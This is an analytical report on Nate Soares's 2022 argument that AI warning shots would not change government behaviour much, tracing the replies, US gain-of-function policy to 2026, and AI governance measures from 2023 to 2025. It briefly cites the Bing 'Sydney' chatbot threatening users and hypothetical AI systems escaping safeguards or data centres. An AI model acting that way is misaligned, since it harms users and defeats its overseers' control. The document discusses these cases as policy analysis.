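# Nate Soares's 2022 claim that AI warning shots would not change much, and what has happened since

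## What Soares argued in October 2022

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is an event that does limited or no harm but shows that a much larger danger is real. Many people who worry about AI risk have hoped that a warning shot would come in time and that governments would then act. On 6 October 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued against expecting governments to respond that way in a short post, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. MIRI is a nonprofit that works on the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Soares later wrote a book on the subject, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

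Soares published the post under the username So8res on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, and on its sister site for technical research, the Alignment Forum. He also posted it on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruists (EAs), who try to do the most good with a given amount of resources. He most wanted to reach EAs because many of them were planning careers in AI policy.

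Soares's evidence was the response to COVID-19, particularly the failure to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more deadly in order to study them. Soares and Yudkowsky note in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on their book's website, that pathogens escape from laboratories fairly regularly despite safety rules. The research could therefore start the kind of pandemic that its practitioners hope to prevent. Nobody has settled whether COVID-19 itself began with a leak, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because even a small chance that such research had just killed millions of people would have been reason enough to stop the riskiest of it.

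Writers on AI use "warning shot" in different senses, which affects how Soares's claim can be read. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term to a 2019 article by Paul Christiano and distinguishes a broad sense from a narrow one that requires something like mass death. If an AI system tried to break out of its safeguards and its developers caught it before it did any harm, that would be a warning shot only in the broad sense. Other definitions include how people respond to the event. *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo 2020) requires the event to make a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as officials and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin). The EA Forum's wiki entry, *Warning shot*, defines it as a global catastrophe that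 indirectly lowers existential risk by raising concern.

Under those last two definitions, an alarm that nobody heeds is not a warning shot, so Soares's title comes close to contradicting itself. His argument only makes sense if the event is defined separately from the reaction to it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) makes this separation and calls a warning shot successful only if it leads to effective action. COVID-19 then qualifies as a warning shot about biological risk, though its harm was "limited" only compared with what a worse pathogen could do. The same piece puts the toll at 15 to 35 million extra deaths.

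### The argument from the pandemic

Soares's argument grew out of advice he recalls giving EAs in early 2021, which was to do everything they could to make government sane about biological risk, as a practice run for AI. He reasoned that if they could not get the world to coordinate on banning gain-of-function research just after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, they would not get it to coordinate on AI research, which would be much harder.

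Soares gives two reasons for thinking the AI case is harder. First, enormous forces favour rushing ahead with AI, whereas he describes the economic forces behind the risky biological work as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". Governments also pay for many biological laboratories themselves. Second, the danger from AI is harder to see. In 2021 everyone had just lived through a pandemic, but the argument for expecting a catastrophe from AI was, in Soares's words, "much murkier and more abstract".

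Soares argued that by October 2022 the practice run had achieved "approximately nothing". The world was nowhere near a global ban on gain-of-function research, or any other measure that specialists in biological risk might consider a better target. Governments still funded research that Soares thought was making matters worse, and put no serious money into things that would help, such as vaccine infrastructure. (By August 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, according to the book's website, with little or no coordination elsewhere.) Soares reasoned that if governments failed at the easier task straight after a disaster, nobody should count on them to manage the harder one after an AI incident.

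Soares had made the same point in passing ten weeks earlier, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, published on 27 July 2022. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) He complained that the US federal government had responded to COVID-19 by banning private testing, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and warning citizens not to use such equipment. The hope that an AI warning shot would wake people up sounded to him like "wishful thinking" from a world that had handled the pandemic competently.

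Soares argues from an easier case to a harder one, and his argument depends on three claims. The first is that restraining AI is harder than restraining virus research. The second is that failure at the easier task is a good predictor of failure at the harder one. The third is that people made a real attempt at the easier task, since the absence of a ban that nobody pushed for is weak evidence of how governments respond to pressure. Soares argues for the first claim at some length, and it seems very hard to dispute. He gives much less support for the other two. He refers to a "valiant effort" on pandemic policy without naming a campaign, a bill or an organisation, and he assumes that a government's competence carries over from one subject to another. Several of the replies in 2022 criticised that assumption.

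Soares addresses two reasons that people had given him for hope. One is that the government action AI requires may be neither large nor precise. Soares says he does not understand this view and offers two guesses at the reasoning behind it. Perhaps AI will go well by default, as long as governments do not use antitrust law to break up a company that is about to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). Or perhaps AI will go well as long as no authoritarian regime builds it first, and governments are good at working against authoritarian regimes. He doubts that anyone who holds the view would accept either guess as a fair statement of it. The guesses do not refute the view, and Soares does not claim that they do. He later grants that "we never needed government support anyway" is a defensible position. It differs from the position he is criticizing,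 because someone who thinks government help is unnecessary does not need a warning shot to bring it about.

The other reason for hope is that a government that ignored EAs in 2021 might listen to them in twenty years, when they would be senior. They had begun to work on pandemic policy only a few years before COVID-19, and were young and little known among the many people advising governments. If so, the failure over COVID-19 is mostly evidence of the advisers' inexperience, and only weak evidence about the government. Soares has "some sympathy" for this argument, but doubts that sane advisers have much influence, and wishes there were a test of their influence as decisive as the pandemic was for governments.

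Soares then asks anyone who thinks that government support is necessary, and that a warning shot will produce it, to explain why the voices of reason would be "so much louder and more effectual in 2041 than they were in 2021". Soares adds that such explanations deserve the suspicion people usually have when a party member is certain that the party will soon become popular, take power and carry out its programme. The demand is fair and is probably the most durable part of the post, since it does not depend on exactly how much can be inferred from COVID-19. It also assumes a long wait, whereas the first widely recognised AI warning shot came in July 2026, which gave the advisers less than four years to become senior.

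### The law of continued failure and Bensinger's comment

A single failure, even a very large one, is weak evidence for a general prediction. The post ends by referring readers to two earlier pieces, which together supply much of the theory it leaves out.

One is the "law of continued failure", which Yudkowsky (2017) set out in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He imagines a country that secures all its bank accounts and credit applications with a nine-digit number stored as plain text. He argues that a country incompetent enough to do that is not competent enough to change course after a disaster reveals a hundred million of the numbers, because a country able to respond well would not have made the mistake. He allows that systems that already do nearly everything right, and fail at only one or two steps, can learn from a shock. NASA would be an example. It lost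 three astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, traced the probable causes and went on to land on the Moon.

The law gives a reason to expect the pandemic failure to repeat itself, which Soares's post does not. But the law is a rule of thumb, which Yudkowsky supports with the password example and observations from life. In MIRI's early years, for example, people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He does not survey how governments have behaved after disasters. The exception also makes the law hard to test, because a critic can say that any institution that did learn must have been nearly competent all along.

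Most of Yudkowsky's essay deals with a related problem, that people seldom act on an ambiguous sign until they know others will act too. His main evidence is a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported it. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm gets people out of a building because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He predicted that AI would never provide such an alarm, since the signs would "always" be arguable. If a general panic did break out, he expected it to start for bad reasons and focus on relatively trivial dangers.

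The other piece is a comment by Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, who was more pessimistic. Bensinger thought a warning shot was a realistic possibility, but guessed that it would not come before AI destroyed the world, or would come only six weeks before, when six years were needed. If one did come, he expected a reaction panicky enough to make things worse. The strictest rules would probably fall on the places that were already most careful, slowing down the wrong people. Researchers might resent the intrusion and turn against the subject of safety. Politicians might conclude that AI was powerful and that they should invest far more in it. A more general worry underlies these, which is that handling AI well requires an accurate picture of a complicated problem, and a shock changes only how frightened people are.

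Bensinger also gave probabilities when others pressed him, while warning that they were unstable. By a warning shot he meant something about as sudden as the attacks of 11 September 2001, at least a tenth as shocking and deadly, and widely blamed on AI. An incident that killed nobody would fall well short of this definition. He gave such an event a 12% chance of ever happening. He then imagined a world in which AGI was due in 2050 with a 1% chance of a good outcome, and estimated that a warning shot in 2023 would have an 85% chance of no major effect, a 12% chance of making things a lot worse and a 3% chance of making them a lot better. He therefore mostly agrees with Soares that a warning shot would do little, but thinks a large effect would be four times as likely to be harmful as helpful.

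### What would count as a change

Soares's own post contains no figure of this kind, and nothing in the text is more exact than the word "probably" in its title. He did give a figure for a broader question, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 77% in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a response to an April 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He multiplied 85% for the necessary technology arriving, 95% for its being much harder to build safely than unsafely, and 95% for the unsafe systems then disempowering humanity. The 2022 post also gives no date by which readers could check its prediction. It mentions 2041, but only as a way of saying "twenty years on".

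The post also doesn't define an adequate response, though Soares writes of governments being "sane" or responding "appropriately". His comments on Carlsmith suggest a very high standard: the danger ends only when something decisively prevents any AI system, anywhere, from wiping out the planet. A commenter on the EA Forum copy of the post, explaining Soares's position to a critic, described a similarly high bar, saying that to justify much hope, EAs would have to show that they could get at least one government to perform better than any government ever had. The commenter added that Soares puts more of his hope in companies and thinks the best of them are closer to the bar. This account is second-hand, and Soares makes no claim in the post about how AI companies would react to a warning shot.

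Soares's claim leaves so much unspecified that almost any outcome could be taken to confirm or refute it. This report therefore separates three levels of response, which Soares does not do. The lowest is attention, when the public, officials and researchers notice and begin to worry. The next is measures, when governments or companies adopt rules, such as a duty to report incidents or to test a model before releasing it. The highest is restraint, when somebody limits the development of dangerous AI, so that work that would have gone ahead stops or slows. A response can reach one level without reaching the next. For example, COVID-19 got the whole world's attention and led to lockdowns and vaccination campaigns, but laboratories continued gain-of-function research.

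Soares's claim that a warning shot would not change the picture much is bold if he meant that it would attract little attention. Frightening events usually do get noticed, and a single one that caused widespread public alarm would refute him. The claim is modest if he meant that a warning shot would not lead to restraint. Governments rarely halt a technology that promises great profit and military advantage, so even a forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have predicted that they would not halt it, with a good chance of being right.

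The text of the post better supports the modest reading. Soares's test case is a ban, and the pandemic received plenty of attention. The view he attacks, that "people will wake up as the cliff-edge comes more clearly into view", is about attention leading to something more. But the title is broader than the argument, and readers who took it literally would have expected little to happen at any level. Measures are hard to judge on either reading. A law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would be more than the "approximately nothing" that Soares saw after COVID-19, but by the standard in his comments on Carlsmith it would not reduce the danger.

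## The replies of 2022 and what became of the pandemic comparison

Few of the people who replied to Soares in 2022 expected governments to handle an AI incident well. They disagreed with him mostly about how much the failure over gain-of-function research could prove, and about whether to look to governments for a response.

### Whether failure at an easy task predicts failure at a hard one

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote in the top-rated comment on Soares's post that the only viable counterargument he had heard was that governments are so large and varied that they can be competent at a hard task while failing at an easier one, and that COVID-19 is a single example. He put the remaining hope of sane government behaviour on AGI at perhaps 10%. The objection is therefore milder than it sounds, because those odds are compatible with Soares's title. Kokotajlo added that the objection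 would be more convincing if people could point to governments that had behaved sensibly on problems harder than COVID-19.

Nuclear non-proliferation is the best example anyone offered. The commenter Mau argued that states had far stronger reasons to want nuclear weapons than anybody has to want gain-of-function research, yet the weapons have spread very slowly. Another commenter, LawrenceC, agreed that non-proliferation was probably the harder task, but pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could pressure the smaller states they protected. Mau replied that the concession was enough for Kokotajlo's point. That is correct, because if governments managed the harder task, their failure at the easier one is a poor guide to what they can do elsewhere.

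The nuclear case offers less hope about AI itself. Non-proliferation kept weapons away from states that lacked them while the leading powers kept their own, but restraint on frontier AI would require the leaders to hold back. The commenter jacob_cannell also recalled that once the physicist Leo Szilard had recruited Einstein, Western governments listened to the scientists and responded by building the bomb as fast as they could. On the EA Forum, Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky as saying that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, do not make their owners richer and richer up to some unknown point at which they destroy everyone.

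The other historical cases are easier to explain. Kaj Sotala recalled that Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, had looked into bans and concluded that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons had turned out to be of little use in modern war. Manufacturers could replace CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, with substitutes that worked equally well. Kokotajlo's tentative example, the repair of the Y2K date bug before 2000, fits too, since no company wanted its computers to fail. Sotala was citing Sandberg from memory, so the conclusion is better treated as a plausible rule than as a research result.

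The rule is a problem for Soares because it implies that gain-of-function research should have been easy to ban. He describes almost no demand for the research, and LawrenceC judged a ban to be about as hard as the one on chemical weapons. Either the rule has exceptions or the research had more support than Soares allowed. But the rule is a bigger problem for anyone hoping for restraint on AI, because a great many people want AI and it makes a lot of money. The historical cases therefore weaken the inference from the pandemic to AI, but they also give a separate reason to be pessimistic about AI.

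The commenter Vaniver defended the inference on grounds of probability, arguing that failure at something that seems easy is surely evidence of being unable to do things that seem hard. Mau agreed that it was some evidence, but not that it was enough to conclude that policy would probably fail. Mau's position seems right. Soares needs the stronger conclusion, and one case does not establish it without the general pessimism about institutions that he takes from Yudkowsky.

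A critic on the EA Forum complained that Soares wrote like someone who had never studied political science. In the critic's view, Soares had assumed that governments act rationally, seen that assumption fail, and concluded that they were hopeless. The critic thought a government's response depends on conditions such as whether the harm could reach decision-makers personally, how sudden it is, and whether officials already have options available. The critic's examples of strong responses included the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

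Bensinger replied that AGI is a harder problem than any of these and requires better performance than any government has yet shown, so a response as good as the one to Y2K would fall short. The reply is consistent, but it relies much less on COVID-19 than Soares does. Soares treats the pandemic as a decisive test, and Bensinger thought the conclusion was secure without it. This version of the argument is unlikely to persuade a reader who does not already share MIRI's view of how hard AGI is.

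### Whether the pandemic was a fair test

Several commenters doubted that people had really tried to get the research banned. One on the EA Forum asked for a list of the campaigns, or even the policy papers, behind the "valiant effort". Another, who had worked on policy in the United Kingdom during the pandemic, had concluded that influencing government was easy. A third described how $30 billion for pandemic preparedness dropped out of President Biden's Build Back Better bill, and blamed a lack of grassroots support. LawrenceC noted that even the EAs who worked on biological risk were mostly not working on gain-of-function research. Vaniver answered that if EAs had passed up such an obvious target, that was a bad sign for their AI policy work too. Even if that is right, it would be evidence about EAs rather than about governments, which were the subject of Soares's claim.

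LawrenceC expected more effort on AI, and thought governments took it more seriously than pandemics because they saw it as a national security issue. The commenter quanticle doubted that this would help, since a government worried about China might try to build dangerous AI first.

Fabian Schimpf objected on different grounds, suggesting that officials had not ignored a warning shot, because they did not think there had been one. The official account was that the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, which gave no reason to ban laboratory work. Bensinger replied that governments were also neglecting vaccine technology, which protects against natural viruses as well as engineered ones. He added that the step from "a virus that may have leaked" to "a virus that leaked" is much smaller than the step from an early AI accident to a hostile superintelligence, so a government that cannot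 take the first will not take the second. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected people to explain away an AI incident too, for example by saying that one company's chief executive was evil.

Later events have supported Schimpf's point. The commenter Roko predicted that strong evidence of a laboratory origin would bring "significant action" on the research. In 2025, a US administration that already believed in a leak took such action without conclusive evidence.

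### AI companies as the audience

The AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah objected that Soares was looking at the wrong audience. Soares treated a warning shot as a way to get governments to act. Hubinger, who was unsure that warning shots would happen, had mainly hoped that they would change the behaviour of companies already sensitive to the risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Shah thought a warning shot would make it clear that the danger was real, which would lead more people to work on alignment and make it easier for them to get companies to adopt particular techniques. He agreed with Soares that this could not replace a technical approach that works.

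This limits Soares's claim more than it contradicts it, since his evidence concerns governments. But his title is too broad, because a warning shot that changed how the leading companies build AI would change the picture even if governments ignored it.

Thomas Larsen, another commenter, made a forecast based on the same idea. He agreed with Soares about governments, but thought that AI researchers mattered more and would be easier to influence. He put the chance of a warning shot at less than 10%. If one happened, he gave an 80% chance that resources would shift towards alignment and that stronger systems would be built more cautiously, and then a 70% chance that this shift would be enough to produce aligned AGI in time. Multiplying these estimates gives the whole path a chance of less than 5.6%.

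Larsen's 80% estimate depended heavily on OpenAI, where he counted about 100 researchers making models more capable and 30 working on alignment. He expected a warning shot to move most of the company's resources to alignment. Habryka did not believe the figure of 30 and offered to bet. A prediction market linked on the EA Forum gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. Larsen's first two steps imply a probability of at most 8%, with no deadline.

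Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made his estimate before reading Larsen's. He gave a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that the alignment community and EAs would have a good plan for responding to it, a 35% chance that they would have enough influence to get the plan carried out, and a 5% chance that the plan would make the difference between doom and a flourishing future. The product is about 0.66%, which Lifland considered high for a single influence on AI risk.

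The two totals measure different things. Larsen's includes worlds in which people would have solved alignment anyway, while Lifland assumed the world was heading for doom and asked how often a warning shot would save it. Larsen and Lifland probably also had different events in mind. Lifland counted anything that made people scared of AI, even if it did not resemble what alignment researchers fear most, which may explain much of the gap between his 75% and Larsen's 10%.

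Setting the first factor to 1 gives what each expected once a warning shot had happened. Larsen's figure rises to 56% and Lifland's to about 0.9%, a more than sixtyfold difference. The original totals differed less than ninefold, because Larsen's doubt that a warning shot would come had offset much of his optimism about the response. Some of the gap comes from the different questions, but the main dispute was over what follows a warning shot. For anyone who counts an incident without mass deaths as a warning shot, the first factor has no longer been a forecast since July 2026.

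### Gain-of-function policy from 2014 to 2026

One commenter on the EA Forum asked whether Soares would be more optimistic about warning shots if governments restricted gain-of-function research within the next year. The United States did introduce a restriction, but only in 2025.

An earlier pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped funding new experiments that would make viruses such as avian influenza, SARS and MERS more dangerous. Steenhuysen (2017) reported in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs* that the pause followed a series of safety breaches with anthrax and avian flu at federal laboratories. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, ended it on 19 December 2017 and announced that a new framework would guide funding decisions instead (*Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function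 Research Projects*, 2017).

Vaniver cited this episode as a reason for pessimism, since the government had lifted the restriction. It is also some evidence against Soares, because laboratory accidents far smaller than a pandemic stopped federal funding for three years.

The first attempt at a new restriction after COVID-19 failed. In October 2021 the Republican senator Roger Marshall introduced a bill to deny federal research grants to any institution that conducts gain-of-function research, which goes further than refusing to fund the experiments themselves. ProPublica's *Viral Gain of Function Research Moratorium Act* (2021) lists ten cosponsors, all Republicans, and no action after the day the bill was introduced, when the Senate sent it to committee. Soares's "approximately nothing" was therefore a fair description of US restrictions in October 2022.

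In May 2024 the White House issued new rules that subjected more experiments to special review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed the rules to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, and noted that they were narrower than an earlier proposal. The rules were never put into practice. They were due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to revise or replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

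The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), required agencies to end federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. NIH stopped accepting applications for such work two days later. The order set a 120-day deadline for the new policy, which arrived in July 2026, more than ten months late.

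The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turns the suspension into a standing ban on federal funding. The ban covers work on any disease-causing agent if the work is meant to produce one of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. An independent body must review borderline projects. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and its eligibility for future funding for up to five years.

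The ban covers only federally funded work. An institution that takes federal grants must report dangerous work funded by others, but the policy does not forbid it, and stopping all such work would require a new law, according to the policy. The 2025 order had called for a legislative proposal within 180 days, but the 2026 policy leaves the matter to a working group. A House bill to write the order into law dates from July 2025, according to LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB4729* (2025).

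The policy set deadlines of mid-October 2026 for the review body, mid-November for guidance to institutions, and mid-January 2027 for the institutions' own procedures. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the guidance and the review system are in place, so the research stays suspended if they are delayed.

There is much less to report from other countries. In July 2026 HHS, the US health department, encouraged them to join in ending the research, which suggests that a global ban was not close.

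### Whether the American restriction counts against Soares

Soares complained in 2022 that the government was still funding research that made matters worse. The United States no longer funds the work of this kind that the order covers. A government has limited dangerous research and cited the pandemic as a reason, so the response has gone beyond attention and new rules to include some actual restraint. If Soares's claim is read to mean that this would never happen, this counts against it.

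However, his stated test was a global ban, and a funding rule in one country falls far short of that. Laboratories with private or foreign money can continue, and a later president could withdraw the policy without asking Congress. Still, a global ban may be a stricter test than AI requires. Mau argued in 2022 that a few countries control essential steps in making advanced chips, so those countries could shape AI development everywhere for a time. If that is right, national restrictions could be more effective against AI than against virus research, which has no comparable bottleneck.

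The politics behind the order make it harder to interpret. It accuses the Biden administration of recklessness "even after COVID-19 revealed the risk of such practices", and Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* presented the lab-leak theory as the order's rationale. But the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for tighter oversight, cautiously backed the order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* placed it in a bipartisan tradition of guarding against biological catastrophe, but warned that it threatened research that protects people.

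The restriction is real, but the partisan motives behind it make it weak evidence for the hope Soares was attacking, that sane advisers would gain influence as they became more senior. The order fits better with a point he and Yudkowsky made on the If Anyone Builds It website in August 2025. They wrote that some US officials had wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government before the September 2001 attacks and then used the attacks as their opportunity, and they thought politicians might use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. On the same page they worried that politics had made gain-of-function research harder to deal with, but within a year politics had led to the funding ban.

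The resulting restrictions on pathogen research may not be good policy. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Lipsitch said agencies could apply the 2026 policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in doing the research safely instead of risking a ban on useful work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. These complaints resemble Bensinger's fear that a frightened government would restrict the wrong people, although scientists whose funding is at stake have their own reasons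 to object.

On balance, the restriction undermines Soares's premise more than his conclusion. The easier task proved partly achievable, so the pandemic is a weaker basis for predicting total failure on AI. But the US restriction was national, incomplete and easy to reverse, and it came more than five years after the pandemic began. The same delay after the AI incident of July 2026 would put a comparable restriction in the second half of 2031.

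## The response to ChatGPT and to expert warnings, 2023 to 2025

Governments began to respond to AI well before any accident forced them to. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight weeks after Soares's post. Within a year, thousands of people had signed public warnings about AI, President Biden had issued an order on AI safety, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a joint declaration at a summit on the subject.

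The response to ChatGPT and the expert warnings is an imperfect test of Soares's claim, because nothing had gone badly wrong. People took notice because a product worked far better than they had expected, and because well-known scientists then said they were worried. The episode bears more directly on the wider hope Soares attacked, that people would wake up as the danger became visible. It could also provide stronger evidence against his claim than for it. If governments had restrained AI without an accident, it would be hard to argue that they would fail to do so after one, whereas a lack of restraint in 2023 would leave open what a real accident might do.

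The closest thing to an accident in those months was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In long conversations it used the name Sydney and wrote messages declaring love for a journalist and threatening users. It also wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear access codes. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and Sydney became a joke. Soares and Yudkowsky later listed it among ignored warning signs in *The Lemoine Effect*, a page on their book's website.

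Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, concluded from this case that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so one person can see a narrow escape where another sees a minor bug that engineers have patched. The early failures of a weak system also look inept. Gwern compared them to a death threat from a small child, which is funny because the child cannot carry it out. People get used to such failures and may count them as evidence of safety, as some do with the near misses of the Cold War.

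Gwern's remark explains why Sydney changed so little, and it applies to any incident in which nobody gets hurt. But many people did reach the conclusion in 2023 without an accident, after scientists they trusted told them how to interpret ChatGPT.

### The public warnings

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) reports that more than 30,000 people signed. It also describes a conflict the letter exposed between people worried about AI's present effects on society and people worried about more powerful future systems. No leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched a competing AI company, xAI, within months.

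On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field according to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025).

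A signature was not always a strong endorsement. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but within days wrote that he should learn not to join group statements. He agreed in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that catastrophic risk was worth worrying about, but expected people to see new dangers coming "long before they get here", much the same hope that Soares had attacked.

Even opponents of the warnings said they got attention. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, called 2023 the year that extinction risk from AI "went mainstream", while arguing that the people who control AI are a greater danger than the technology. In TIME, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. His article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing,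 according to Stewart (2024), in MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*. In December 2023, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking attendees for their "p(doom)", their probability of a catastrophe.

### What governments and companies adopted

The table gives the main warnings and measures in order of date, with their status in December 2026.

| Warning or measure | What it required | Binding? | In force now? |
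|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | No | Never adopted |
| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Nothing specific | No | Not a rule |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models report safety tests to the government | Yes | No, revoked January 2025 |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Countries cooperate in studying the risks | No | Stands as a statement |
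| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies publish safety frameworks and keep to their own risk limits | No | Stands as a promise |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents | Yes | Yes, for these models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, audits, a means of shutdown, no release at unreasonable risk | Would have been | No, vetoed September 2024 |
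| Paris statement, February 2025 | General principles for inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Stands, without the US and UK |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Similar to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | Not until January 2027 |

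Biden's order was the strongest step the US federal government took in these years. It required AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term, and three days later issued his own order, which effectively ended the testing requirements, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

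The summits followed a similar course. China and the United States both signed the declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary on LessWrong, complained that the declaration neglected existential risk, though the declaration does mention "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The commentary still judged the summit a success, partly because it led the biggest AI companies to publish safety policies.

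At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level. This is a promise of restraint, but each company chooses its own limit and no outsider can enforce it. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the EA Forum, rated the promise above almost any other of its kind, but noted that hardly anyone checked whether companies followed their existing safety documents. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 only twelve companies had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the twenty that made the promise had not.

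The Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about investment and opportunity. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign even its general statement.

The EU AI Act has lasted better, but it is only partly a response to ChatGPT, since the European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The rules for the most capable general-purpose models took shape later, in negotiations that continued through 2023. They let the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and no law on the list comes closer to restraint. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring.

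California shows most clearly which AI rules legislators could get signed into law. SB 1047 would have forbidden developers to release a model that carried an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the earlier bill's requirements to publish plans and report incidents but did not ban the release of risky models or require a means of shutdown or audits.

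Some in Washington opposed even disclosure requirements. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

### Barnett's prediction that society would respond

During the Bletchley summit, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that the pessimists had already been proved wrong. He thought stories about AI risk usually relied on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity". In one of his examples, an AI model tries to escape from its data centre and the public forgets about it as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. He pointed out that governments had acted in 2023, while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected society to give AI "something approaching both the attention and diligence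 it deserves".

Barnett predicted that regulation would become stricter and broader as AI grew more powerful, and that governments would "overwhelmingly adopt reasonable-looking regulations" against the most obvious risks. He gave a probability of 60% to 90% that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulation, for example, or have a second model check its answers for lies. He reasoned that people often listen to experts, and that AI would improve gradually enough for regulators to study its failures. He acknowledged that the rules might be badly designed, or that alignment might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy, he stressed that he was describing where regulation was heading and did not think existing policies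 were sufficient.

One commenter on the LessWrong copy conceded that much of the community had misjudged how much regulation would come and how quickly. On the EA Forum, Harrison Durland thought the recent news should shift the views of pessimists such as Soares, but he worried that governments would delay their measures, weaken them or divert them to lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis.

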